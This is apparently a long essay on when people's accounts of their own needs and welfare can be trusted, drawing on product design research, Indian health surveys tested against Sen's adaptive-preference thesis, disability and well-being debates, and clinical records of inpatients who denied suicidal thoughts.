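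The retired teacher with failing hearing shows how this might work outside an office. Suppose a hearing-aid designer joins her for dinner with friends and sees her walk past two empty chairs to sit in a corner. If the designer asks what she needs from a hearing aid, the teacher may say she manages fine. If the designer instead asks what would have happened in one of the other chairs, the teacher may remember that the kitchen noise was behind her the last time she sat there. The designer suggests that noise is the problem, but the teacher says she can put up with noise as long as she can see people's lips. The designer could not have learned this just by watching, and would have had no reason to ask about the chairs if she had not been at the dinner.

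Asking on the spot also avoids some of the memory problems that Ericsson and Simon described. But the method takes hours for each person, and people may behave differently when a designer is watching. It is also poor at finding what people have given up. If the teacher has stopped accepting dinner invitations, the designer will see a woman eating alone and may not guess that her hearing has anything to do with it.

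### Is observation the only way?

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, make a stronger claim for watching people. They describe an "articulability gap" between what consumers would prefer and what they can say, often because consumers have never come across a product that satisfies the preference. Their main example is the touchscreen smartphone. They argue that consumers in 2006 could not have said they wanted to navigate by swiping, because they had never encountered the possibility.

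On this argument, surveys and interviews bring out only what people can put into words when prompted, and focus groups settle on preferences people can already express and compare. AI systems trained on language have the same limit, because their training text cannot contain a preference that nobody has expressed. De Freitas and colleagues expect this limit to persist however large the systems become. They conclude that the only way to find unexpressed preferences is to watch people work around the failings of existing products.

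A questionnaire in 2006 would probably not have produced the touchscreen, and observation probably would not have either. A researcher watching people use their phones could have seen them pressing tiny keys and squinting at small screens. She would have learned that something was wrong, but somebody would still have had to think of swiping. The argument about AI has a similar gap. An AI system may find no request for a touchscreen in its training text, but it could find thousands of complaints about keys and screens and suggest a solution that none of the complainers had mentioned.

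A third option, besides asking and watching, is to show people something and let them react. The touchscreen example supports this at least as well as it supports observation. If consumers lacked the words because no product had shown them what was possible, a working model should help to supply them. Polanyi discussed a similar case, in which the police show a witness a collection of noses, mouths and other features. She could put together a reasonable likeness of a face that she could not have described, even though she still could not say how she matched the features to her memory.

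De Freitas and colleagues give some evidence for this approach. When researchers showed experienced car-design managers a set of machine-generated designs, the managers began to discuss details they had registered before but not put into words, such as the front overhang and the slope of the hood. De Freitas and colleagues treat this as a way for managers to discover their own ideas, not as a way to measure what customers want. That caution is reasonable, because car designers have a professional vocabulary for hoods, while an ordinary buyer might only be able to say that one car looks angry. Still, the buyer could choose between two cars, and a designer could vary one feature at a time to learn which of them she was reacting to.

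The best reply on behalf of observation is that someone must already have a good idea before there is anything to show. Matsushita's experience supports this reply. In 1984 its planners went to the United States to observe daily life, and noticed more working women, simpler home cooking and poorer diets. They saw the same trends in Japan and decided to make appliances that would produce good food with little effort. Later, several managers and members of the team took the prototype home, where their families baked with it and commented on the results. The planners found the problem by watching, and the families helped to test the answer by using it. (A Matsushita subsidiary had dropped an earlier automatic bakery in 1980, partly because it expected little demand.)

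Besides watching people, De Freitas and colleagues recommend working with lead users, people whose needs are too extreme for existing products to meet and who have built something of their own. A lead user who can't explain her need in general terms can still show a designer what she made.

Reactions can mislead too. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people form many preferences on the spot, depending on the setting and the alternatives available. A buyer's opinion of a candle may change with its jar or with the candle beside it. Similarly, a designer who shows people three bad chairs will learn only which of the three they prefer. People also tend to stick with what they have, so they may dislike something new at first and later be glad of it. Some will praise anything to be polite, which pushes the likelihood ratio of their praise towards 1. Even sales can be ambiguous, since the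 Home Bakery topped the list of Mother's Day gifts and many of its buyers were probably guessing what somebody else would like.

These problems are smaller when people can live with several options for a while. If the teacher tries three hearing aids at home for a month each, what she still wears to dinner in the fourth week is probably a better guide to her needs than what she called comfortable in the clinic.

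## Whether deprived people in India report less illness

The retired teacher can learn what she wants from a month at home with a hearing aid only because somebody has offered her one. Many people have had so little for so long that they have stopped wanting what they lack, or never wanted it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought he saw the effects of this in Indian health surveys, where some of the worst-off people reported the least illness. Other researchers later checked his interpretation against the answers of hundreds of thousands of individuals and found only partial support for it.

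### Sour grapes and small mercies

The political theorist Jon Elster based his model of adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes, tells himself they are sour and no longer wants them. As the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought the fox does this unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His definition covers only how the preference arose, not whether the fox would be better off with the grapes.

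Sen (1987) argued in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that deprived people may see no prospect of change, accept the established order and limit their desires to what seems possible. This is sensible because it spares them constant disappointment, but a researcher who measures welfare by happiness or satisfied desires will then find little wrong with their lives.

Some writers on India had gone further and doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in its villages. They said a typical rural woman would not understand a question about her own welfare, or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen replied that undernourishment harms her whether or not she sees her interests as separate from her family's, and that not seeing them as separate helps keep the shares of food and medicine unequal. He could also point to evidence that did not depend on what anyone said. India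 had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women alive when he was writing.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues that Elster's account does not fit all the cases people worry about. It fits someone who wanted a thing and gave it up, but not a girl who never wanted to go to school because no girl in her village had ever gone. It also fits a man who stops wanting a sports car he cannot afford, though his case is no cause for concern. Khader instead defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we think they would not have formed it in better conditions. This definition includes the girl's preference but not the man's, and it does not require that the girl be incapable of thinking for herself.

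Martha Nussbaum's account is similar but less systematic. She lists capabilities, which are things a person should be able to do or be. When people do not want something on the list because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit, she considers the preference adaptive. One objection to both accounts is that they leave an outsider to judge what a good life includes. Disabled people who say their lives go well press this objection with particular force.

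Khader herself is wary of concluding too quickly that people have adapted to deprivation. Suppose a woman in a poor village says she doesn't want to see a doctor about her cough, and an aid worker decides that she has adapted to bad health. He could easily be wrong. She may stay home because the visit would cost a day's wages. She may want to see the doctor but want to pay her daughter's school fees more. Or her life may be going well in ways he doesn't recognise because he comes from a different culture or class. Khader recommends that aid workers talk with people about how a preference affects their lives before trying to change anything.

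How common adaptive preferences are is a separate question. Robeyns describes research by Tania Burchardt on people in the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. That looks like adaptation, although a teenager from a poor family may also have had good reasons to start earning. David Clark, who reviewed the evidence in development studies, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. He also points out in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that measuring capabilities instead of happiness, the remedy critics of happiness measures usually propose, does not remove the problem. One reason, according to Robeyns, is that deprived people who help choose which capabilities count may leave out the ones they have given up on.

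Indian health surveys provide a much larger body of evidence, but they record reports of illness rather than preferences. A man who reports less illness than he has may have lowered his standard for what counts as being ill, or may never have learned that doctors can treat a cough like his, but he might still badly want medicine. At most, then, the surveys can show that deprived people have come to regard bad health as normal, not what they have stopped wanting.

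### The widows of Singur

The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, in Bengal, in 1944, the year after a famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reports that far fewer widows than widowers said they were in poor health. Sen took the widows' answers as a sign of how little they had come to expect, not as evidence that they were really so much healthier.

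He may have been right, but proving it would require independent evidence that the widows were unwell. The widowers may also have been older or frailer than the widows, if healthier widowers tended to remarry. Relatives may have answered for some of the women.

The pattern does not appear in more recent surveys. In the national survey of 2004, older widows reported 13% more illness than older widowers. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Ageing Study in India, in 2017–18, more widows than widowers had several illnesses at once or a functional disability.

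Something similar seems to have happened among women in general. India's National Sample Survey, a government household survey, has covered illness at intervals since 1953. The rates below are for rural areas and come from *Morbidity in India since 1944*, by Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap.

| Survey | Men ill, per 1,000 | Women ill, per 1,000 | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | 68 | 61 | 0.90 |
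| 1973–74 | 24 | 21 | 0.86 |
| 1986–87 | 64 | 63 | 0.98 |
| 1995–96 | 54 | 57 | 1.06 |
| 2004 | 83 | 93 | 1.12 |
| 2014 | 80 | 99 | 1.24 |

The surveys defined and counted illness differently, so the rates are not comparable across rows. The ratios in the last column are safer to compare, because each survey used the same definition for men and women. In towns the ratio rose even more, from 0.89 to 1.34.

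Sen had written that political and economic change could alter how women perceive their own interests, and the rising ratio is what he would have expected. But the women may also have become less healthy relative to the men, most obviously if more of them were living into old age, and the figures make no allowance for age. The definition used in the 1950s may have hidden some women's illnesses too. It counted people as ill only if they took to bed, went on a sick diet or could not carry out their normal duties for at least a day. A woman with a fever who had nobody else to cook the dinner might not have qualified. (This cannot explain the 1973–74 figures, since by then the survey was counting anyone who felt ill.)

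### Kerala and Bihar

Sen's best-known evidence compares Indian states. Kerala has high literacy and long life expectancy, while Bihar has poor schools and poor medical care. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen pointed out that Kerala nevertheless had by far the highest rate of reported illness in India, while states like Bihar had the lowest. He concluded that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their own illnesses, so a low rate of reported illness in Bihar does not mean that there is little illness there.

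The gap in reported illness between Kerala and Bihar has lasted for decades. In 1973–74, the rate of new illness was 197% above the national average in rural Kerala and 63% below it in rural Bihar. In 2014, the survey found that 89 per 1,000 people in rural India had been ill in the previous 15 days. Srinivasan and colleagues' state figures work out to about 310 per 1,000 in rural Kerala and 56 in rural Bihar.

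Part of the fivefold difference in reported illness between Kerala and Bihar is probably real, though almost certainly not all of it. People in Kerala live longer, so more of them reach the ages at which illness is common. Medical care there also keeps alive people with heart disease or diabetes who might have died in Bihar. Good care has helped these people, and they will truthfully report more illness for the rest of their lives.

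Sen's strongest reply is a comparison with the United States. He found that, disease by disease, Kerala reported higher rates than the rest of India, and the United States reported higher rates still. If he is right, the pattern can't be explained entirely by richer places having more diseases of old age. Comparing people of the same age would still be better, because longer survival can raise the rate of a single disease as well as the total.

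He had pointed out in an earlier lecture that regular use of medical services makes people less ill but also more aware of the illnesses they have. A villager with undiagnosed diabetes may know only that he is always tired, but after a blood test he can tell the next interviewer that he has diabetes. Changes over time give this some support. According to *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India*, reported illness doubled between 1995 and 2014, and reported heart and circulatory disease rose almost sevenfold. It seems more likely that many more people were diagnosed than that heart disease itself increased so much in twenty years. The survey office also thought greater health consciousness was probably the reason for the overall rise. Srinivasan and colleagues object that the 1995–96 survey covered a whole year and the surveys of 2004 and 2014 only January to June,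 so part of the increase may be seasonal.

If people in Bihar mention only their worst illnesses, the illnesses they do mention should last longer. Srinivasan and colleagues found this pattern in 1973–74, when short-term illnesses from which people recovered lasted 17% longer than the national average in rural Bihar and 17% less in rural Kerala. They treat this as a general contrast between the northern states and Kerala, but their own charts for 2014 contradict it. That year, the same kind of illness lasted 11% less than average in rural Bihar and 5% longer in rural Kerala, even though the gap in reported illness was still enormous.

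### When researchers compare individuals

In Indian surveys from 1995 to 2004, people with less schooling reported more illness. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) used these surveys to test whether educated and well-off people report more illness, as might be expected if schooling and money make people better at noticing it. Srinivasan and colleagues report that people with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting an illness (odds ratio 1.49, 95% interval 1.42 to 1.56). For sickness in the previous 15 days, the gap between people with no schooling and people with more than a secondary education was larger, at about 2.5 times.

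Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the test with the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people in 65,932 households. They analysed whether each person had an ailment in the previous 15 days and whether those aged 60 and over were in poor health. Each odds ratio below is adjusted for the other factors and for age, sex, religion and social group.

| Comparison | Recent ailment, all ages | Poor health, aged 60 and over |
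|---|---|---|
| Primary schooling, against none | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Secondary schooling, against none | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Post-secondary, against none | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Each extra 100 rupees of monthly spending per person | 1.006 | 1.002 |
| Bihar, against Kerala | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Tamil Nadu, against Kerala | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Answering for oneself, against someone else answering | 1.68 | 1.23 |

The paper's abstract describes reported illness as falling with socio-economic status, but its conclusion describes it as rising, which may mislead anyone who reads only the conclusion. In the tables, reported illness falls steeply with schooling and rises slightly with spending. An extra 1,000 rupees of monthly spending per person is associated with about 6% higher odds of a recent ailment.

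Age could explain part of the schooling gap. The analysis of recent ailments puts everyone from 6 to 61 into one age group, so it compares a labourer of 58 who never went to school with a graduate of 23 without accounting for their difference in age. Among people over 60, however, the analysis takes account of exact age, and the gap is wider.

Money may work differently from schooling because it pays for doctors. Dilip (2002) used the 1995–96 survey and found a much stronger effect of spending within Kerala. People in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest, and reported illness was also higher in the more developed south of the state. Dilip concluded that being able to reach and afford a doctor could create artificial differences between groups. This is the best individual evidence for Sen's mechanism, though illness can also increase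 a family's spending.

The table also contains a result that neither Sen nor his critics discuss. People in Bihar had less than half the odds of reporting a recent ailment compared with people in Tamil Nadu, another southern state where reported illness is high. But older people in Bihar had about two and a half times the odds of describing their health as poor compared with older people in Tamil Nadu, so they do not seem to think they are well. This may be because people can tell that their health is bad without a doctor, but may need one to name an ailment. If so, people in Bihar lack diagnoses, and Sen goes too far in describing a low perception of illness.

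In all these surveys, the head of the household usually answers for everyone, which seriously weakens them as evidence about adaptation. People who answered for themselves had 1.68 times the odds of a reported ailment, compared with people for whom somebody else answered. So a wife in Bihar may be recorded as healthy because her husband answered for her and had not noticed her illness, rather than because she has grown used to it.

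### How both patterns can be true

An invented example with 1,000 people in each of two states shows that the comparison of states and the comparison of individuals are consistent, even though they seem to contradict each other.

| | With schooling | Without schooling | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state | 225 of 900 report illness (25%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| Northern state | 30 of 500 (6%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |

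In both states, people without schooling report more illness than people with schooling. But the state with more schooling reports far more illness overall. Pooling the two states therefore gives rates of 18% for people with schooling and 13% for people without it, which wrongly suggests that schooling increases reported illness.

Something about Kerala must be raising reports of illness among people at every level of education. It could be a clinic in every village, neighbours who talk about their blood pressure, or an older population. Sen's claim was partly about such surroundings, so a comparison of individuals within a state cannot refute it. But comparing Kerala with Bihar cannot show that an uneducated person in Kerala notices less illness than an educated neighbour, so it does not support the argument that the poor don't know they are ill.

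Reported illness depends on both how much illness people have and how much of it they report. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 poor people are ill and half of them say so, while 150 of 1,000 rich people are ill and four-fifths of them say so. In the terms used for the hearing clinic, the question has a sensitivity of 50% among the poor and 80% among the rich. The survey will record 200 ill people among the poor and 120 among the rich, which gives an odds ratio of 1.8 when the true ratio is 3.8. The poor report more illness even though they leave out a larger share of it.

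Subramanian's result therefore refutes the version of the adaptation argument in which lack of schooling makes people so resigned to illness that they report less of it than their healthier neighbours. It does not refute the milder version, in which the poor are sicker than the surveys suggest. Testing that version requires measuring the illness itself.

### Comparing answers with measured disease

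Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of high blood pressure and lung disease with diagnostic tests of the same people. The reports substantially understated both conditions, which are among the main causes of death in India.

This confirms that Indian surveys miss a lot of disease, but it doesn't by itself confirm Sen's explanation. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a rich man in Kerala who has never had his blood pressure taken will say that he doesn't have it, even though he hasn't lowered his expectations. Lung disease is a better test, because people can notice breathlessness and then get used to it. If deprived people adapt to illness, as Sen argues, the gap between reports and tests for either condition should be larger among them than among others who have it.

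*Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) comes closer to testing this. It used the 1995–96 survey, which asked people to rate their health and also recorded disabilities and other signs of ill health, so researchers can check whether people in similar condition rate themselves differently. Chen and Mahal compared groups by sex, education, region and town or village residence, and found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health. Two women with the same disabilities might therefore give different ratings because they live in different parts of the country. This supports Sen's emphasis on surroundings and suggests that his interest in women was justified. One weakness is that the signs of ill health also came from a household survey, although lowered standards have less room to affect an answer about whether someone can walk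 than one about how she feels.

Even so, people's ratings of their own health contain a lot of information. In the 2014 survey, older people who could not move about freely had 11 times the odds of reporting poor health. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* describes a review by Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini, who found that in most studies self-ratings helped predict who would die, even after accounting for other information. A person may feel that something is wrong before a doctor can diagnose it. Onur and Velamuri also accept self-reports as reasonable measures of overall health, but criticize their use for specific diseases.

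There is also a practical reason to keep asking people about their health. *Distribution of self-reported health in India* points out that it is rarely feasible to measure blood pressure, anaemia and diabetes consistently across a poor country year after year. Deaths are easier to count accurately, but counting them comes too late to help the people who died and gives little information about illnesses that make life miserable without ending it.

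The choice of measure affects who gets help. A ministry that distributed doctors according to reported illness would send five times as many per head to rural Kerala as to rural Bihar. If it used older people's ratings of their own health instead, the gap would be considerably smaller. The ministry could narrow the gap further by asking each woman directly, and by asking both whether she has been ill and whether she can walk to the well.

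## Disabled people who say their lives go well

Sen took the Singur widows' answers as a sign of how little they had learned to expect. Many people react similarly when someone with a serious disability says her life is going well. They assume she has got used to something bad, but in her case they may be wrong.

### High ratings and low expectations

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) report on interviews with 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outside observers would think these people were living undesirable lives.

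Just over half is a small majority, and the figure alone does not show how often people without disabilities would say the same. The gap between disabled people's answers and other people's expectations is what needs explaining. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 experiment in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Not Dead Yet (1999), an advocacy group that opposes assisted suicide, cites a wider gap from a study of people paralysed by high spinal injuries. Of these patients, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of their emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected to rate their own that highly if they had the same injury. An advocacy group will naturally choose figures that help its case, and "average" may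 mean different things to a patient and a nurse, but these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

In most of the studies that the philosopher Avram Hiller reviewed, disabled people rated their well-being somewhat lower than other people did, and people with certain disabilities rated theirs much lower. Hiller also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. Outsiders are therefore right that disability tends to lower people's ratings, but they greatly overestimate how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) relies on Hiller's review to correct some writers' conclusion that disabled people are as satisfied with their lives as everyone else.

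### A week of dialysis patients' moods

Healthy people might underestimate how happy dialysis patients are because they overestimate how bad dialysis is. Or patients might say they are happier than they are, perhaps because they don't want to seem like complainers or because they remember their best moments most easily. Healthy people might also underrate their own moods, and therefore everyone else's. To test these explanations, Riis and colleagues recorded people's moods during the day instead of relying on memory.

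One study compared 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on dialysis three times a week, with 49 healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment within each 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. Participants rated how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), and answered questions about particular emotions, pain and tiredness. Patients responded 39 times on average and healthy participants 43 times. A patient who wants to seem cheerful would probably find it harder to exaggerate 39 times in a week than once in an interview.

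| Measure | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mood when the computer beeped (−2 to 2) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole (−3 to 3) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Pain or discomfort (0 to 6) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Tiredness (0 to 6) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Own estimate of mood in a typical week, made beforehand (−2 to 2) | 0.78 | 0.67 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was small, so the groups may still have differed in happiness. A rough 95% interval for the difference in mood, calculated from the published test result, runs from patients being 0.06 points happier to 0.32 points less happy. Even 0.32 points is only 8% of the scale's length.

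The last row, from the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Riis et al. (2005)*, bears on the suspicion that patients exaggerate. Patients' estimates of their moods were only 0.08 points above the moods they later recorded. Healthy participants' estimates were 0.16 points too low, and they also underrated their moods when they looked back on the week. If only the two groups' estimates had been compared, the patients would have seemed slightly happier.

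At the end of the week, the healthy participants read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their moods would be if they had lived that way for at least a year. They expected worse moods than the patients had. According to the British Psychological Society, the patients also overestimated the difference health would make. They predicted that their moods would be much better if they had never had kidney disease, yet the healthy participants' moods were at most a little better than theirs. This is some evidence against the sour-grapes explanation, because the patients seem to have thought that health would make them happier than it makes most healthy people.

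The study's participants may not have been typical. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who felt worst may have been the least willing to carry a beeping computer around. The researchers anticipated this and asked the patients who declined to take part to rate their typical mood, but a single rating made during dialysis is weaker evidence than a week of repeated ratings. The healthy participants had answered a newspaper advertisement, so they may have been unusual too.

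Patients may also have changed their standards. Someone who has been ill for years might call a mood "slightly pleasant" that she would once have called neutral, and mood has no equivalent of the sleep researchers' reaction test. The study is good evidence that patients do not exaggerate in interviews or misremember their weeks, but it cannot show that they use the scale as healthy people do.

### Is adapting a mistake?

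Even if the patients have adapted, they may be right that their lives go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people who become disabled learn new skills, compare themselves with different people, choose new goals and get used to unpleasant experiences.

Suppose a mountaineer loses the use of her legs. When she learns to get to the shops in a wheelchair, her life improves on any plausible theory of welfare. When an ache in her shoulders stops bothering her, a hedonist will probably count that as a real improvement. If she loses interest in mountains and joins a choir, a desire theorist can say she is getting what she wants. But an objective list theorist may think she has lost something valuable, whether or not she misses it.

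Saying that she has "only adapted" therefore does not show that she is wrong. Some sceptics accept that disabled people are happy but deny that happiness is enough. The philosopher Dan Brock argues that serious disabilities can prevent valuable activities and limit people's control over their lives. Other sceptics doubt the reports themselves. They suspect that disabled people overstate their well-being because they expect others to discount what they say, or that "my life is good" sometimes means "don't pity me". The dialysis study is a better reply to the second group than to Brock.

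### Barnes's defence

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who writes about physical disability, thinks people are far too ready to explain away what disabled people say. *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) sets out Barnes's arguments and tests how far they go.

Barnes points out that a sceptic could explain away the happiness of almost any minority. The sceptic could tell a contented gay man that he has merely adapted to being gay, and could dismiss his protests as further evidence of adaptation. Most people now think this would be absurd. The sceptic's argument is also circular, at least if he uses Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences, because he has to assume that disability is bad to dismiss the people who say that it isn't.

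Barnes also thinks that dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives can be unjust. She uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than she deserves. If police officers disbelieve a witness because he is black, they wrong him as someone who knows something and can tell others. Barnes argues that people often do the same to disabled people who say that they value being disabled. She adds that "common sense" has a terrible record on which traits are misfortunes, since people used to think that being gay or female was one.

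Marsh shares Barnes's dislike of quick disbelief but finds gaps in her argument. A sceptic can reply that he appeals to adaptation only where he has other reasons to think a condition is bad, so his argument need not extend to gay people. Barnes's appeal to the record of common sense also proves too much. A hermit who says he has no wish or capacity for friendship belongs to a minority too and could use the same record to demand that people believe him, but many people would still think his life was missing something.

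The sceptic's reply works, but his argument then depends on whatever other reasons he has to think that disability is bad. Adaptation can explain why a disabled person disagrees with him, but it cannot show that she is wrong.

### What a person can know about her own case

People who say that their disability is not a misfortune may mean several things, and Marsh thinks some are easier to know than others. A woman who has been deaf from birth is in an excellent position to say that she is happy and values being deaf. If she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is making a claim about a life she has never lived. If she says that deaf people in general are no worse off than hearing people, she is also speaking for many people whose lives she does not know.

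The dialysis patients were quite accurate about their own moods, but probably wrong about how much happier good health would have made them. Their error made illness seem worse than it was, so a person's limited experience does not always support the sceptic's case. Healthy people's experience is limited too. A hearing man who is sure that deafness would have ruined his life has no more experience of being deaf than the deaf woman has of hearing.

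Disabled people also disagree with one another about whether their disabilities are bad for them. Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes about living with brittle bones, says she hates her disability, though not her life, and insists that a routine fall should not leave a child with several fractures. The philosopher Eric Steinhart says that his disabilities, which include depression and osteoarthritis, would be bad for him even in a society without stigma. Marsh points out that even if only 5% or 10% of disabled people greatly disliked their disability because of its physical effects, this could lower the group's average well-being.

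He also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, a condition that leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58% said they did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Yet the survey's subtitle describes a "happy majority" and a "miserable minority". The two majorities must overlap, so some people who were happy with their lives still did not want to be resuscitated.

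### Why no general verdict will do

This disagreement is to be expected if Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo are right that disabilities are high-impact traits. On their view, a disability usually has a large effect on a person's life, but whether that effect is good, bad or mixed depends on the person and her circumstances. Blindness may hardly trouble a musician with helpful friends, but may leave someone else isolated and out of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this view is compatible with disability making people slightly worse off on average. The view rules out the claims that disability is nearly always bad for people and that it nearly always makes no difference.

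If the effects vary this much, an average is a poor guide to any one person's life, and her own answer becomes more valuable. Adaptation evidently does not make everyone give the same answer. Nearly half of the people with moderate to serious disabilities in Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews did not describe their quality of life as good or excellent, and people with certain disabilities give much lower ratings than others. If adaptation made almost every disabled person contented, however badly her life was going, the answer "my life is good" would be about as likely from someone whose life was going badly as from someone whose life was going well. Some of the contented people may still be wrong, but a listener has reason to take the difference between their answers and the others seriously.

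### Being right about one's life but not about one's rights

A person can also be right about her own life and still give others the wrong idea of what they owe her. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the philosopher Jessica Begon calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own good, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

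A hostage who has grown fond of her kidnapper would be better off if she wanted her freedom and got it, and she is entitled to it. The fox in Aesop's fable would also be better off if he wanted the grapes and reached them, but nobody owes him grapes. A widow in Singur who went hungry so that her children could eat may have judged her own interests correctly, given the few choices she had, but her contentment would still not have justified the government in sending food elsewhere.

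Begon thinks a person's rejection of an important opportunity should affect what justice requires only if that person has had a real chance to use it. If employers have always turned a deaf man away, he may sensibly stop caring about a career, but his indifference does not show that deaf people are not entitled to decent work. Unlike Nussbaum, Begon does not require him to value the opportunity once he has it. She also thinks most deaf and blind people already have the opportunities that matter most, unless society excludes them. They use their senses and form friendships, though sometimes in unusual ways.

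Begon's test is harder on people with severe paralysis, because no change in society would let them move about freely. If one of them said that mobility was not important to a good life, she would accept that he may be right about his own life, but she would not let his view decide what other people are owed. This seems fair, since he can be the best judge of how his life is going without being the best judge of what everyone else needs. Begon adds that few people with severe paralysis deny that mobility is valuable.

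### What would justify overruling someone?

Anyone who wants to overrule a disabled person's report of a good life needs evidence other than the disability itself. They should also be willing to apply the same standards to people who say they are happy after emigrating or having a child, because these changes reshape people's lives and preferences too.

How a person came to her view can be a reason to doubt it. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon adopts the philosopher Ben Colburn's test of whether a preference could survive the person's learning what caused it. Suppose a woman gave up her dream of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly discouraged her. If she found this out, she could not accept his opinion of women as her reason. She would have to find a better reason for her choice or reconsider it.

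Barnes suggests looking instead for a clear conflict between the preference and the rest of the person's life, such as constant fear or anxiety. That would probably identify many people in abusive marriages. Begon objects that someone who has absorbed everyday sexism may feel no conflict, while people often feel anxious about things they do want. She admits that nearly everyone has some preferences that would fail her own test. A preference's suspicious origin is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but not enough to show that the person is wrong.

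People's judgments are often better evidence after they have tried the alternative. Someone who could hear until she was 30 can compare hearing with deafness, unlike a person deaf from birth. But becoming disabled usually disrupts a person's life, so an answer given in the first month may reflect the disruption more than the disability. Gaining an ability can be disruptive too, so a person who dislikes a new hearing implant after a week might come to like it. When people cannot try both lives, evidence about how others fared after a similar change can partly substitute for their own comparison.

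The listener should also look for measures that do not assume that disability makes a life worse. Wheelchair users will always score lower on a questionnaire that awards points for walking a mile. Nussbaum once listed the use of all five senses among the capabilities that a flourishing life requires, which meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. She later changed this to being able to use the senses, imagine, think and reason. Measures of mood avoid the problem, as do many ordinary facts about what a person does. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could eat only puréed food, wrote that she ran a therapy practice, owned her home, had a lover and took her blender to restaurants so that she could eat with friends. A doubtful reader could check most of this without taking her word for how she felt.

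### The student who does not want to go to university

Begon discusses disabled people who decide against higher education because universities do not accommodate them. Suppose a 19-year-old wheelchair user works from home as a translator and says her life is good and she does not want to go to university. Her aunt thinks she has talked herself into believing this.

The aunt could begin by asking her niece why. If the niece says that the lecture halls have steps and that the staff treated her as a nuisance when she visited, she has a sensible reason and knows what it is. She may add that she would go if the university were accessible. Her choice is then a good guide to her interests as things stand, but a ministry would be badly wrong to count her among the people who do not want to study.

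She might say instead that university is not for people like her. Begon thinks a person can hold this belief consistently, even after considering where it came from, and still be the authority on her own welfare given what she currently believes. That seems too generous, because the belief is partly about how disabled students get on at university, and it may be false. The aunt could introduce her niece to some disabled students, or help her try an accessible course. If the niece completed a year and still preferred translating at home, the aunt would have much less reason to doubt her.

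Whether the niece's life is going well now is a separate question. The aunt could suggest that her niece record her mood at random moments for a few weeks, and could notice how often her niece sees friends and whether she enjoys her work. The aunt should not treat her niece's not being a student as evidence of a bad life, because that is what they disagree about. If these signs support what the niece says, the aunt should believe her, though she may still suspect that her niece would enjoy university. The university should make its lecture halls accessible in any case.

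## Patients who deny suicidal thoughts

Doctors on a psychiatric ward may have to decide the same afternoon whether to believe a patient who says she isn't thinking about suicide, whereas the translator's aunt can wait a year to find out whether her niece is right about university. The danger is usually that someone will believe these patients too quickly, unlike disabled people who say their lives go well, whom listeners are often too slow to believe.

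### What inpatients last said

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) examined the hospital records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after discharge. For 50 of them, the records included what the patient had last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 had denied having any. The paper's summary gives the 78% figure without mentioning the other 26 patients, so readers can easily assume it covers all 76.

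Staff wrote these notes before they knew how things would end, so hindsight could not have influenced them. The notes show that 60 of the 76 patients (79%) had severe or extreme anxiety or agitation in their last week of life. In one day's notes, staff recorded three times that a patient had denied suicidal thoughts, but also that the patient was pacing, wringing their hands and saying they were afraid of hurting themselves. Anyone who relied on the denials alone would have missed this distress.

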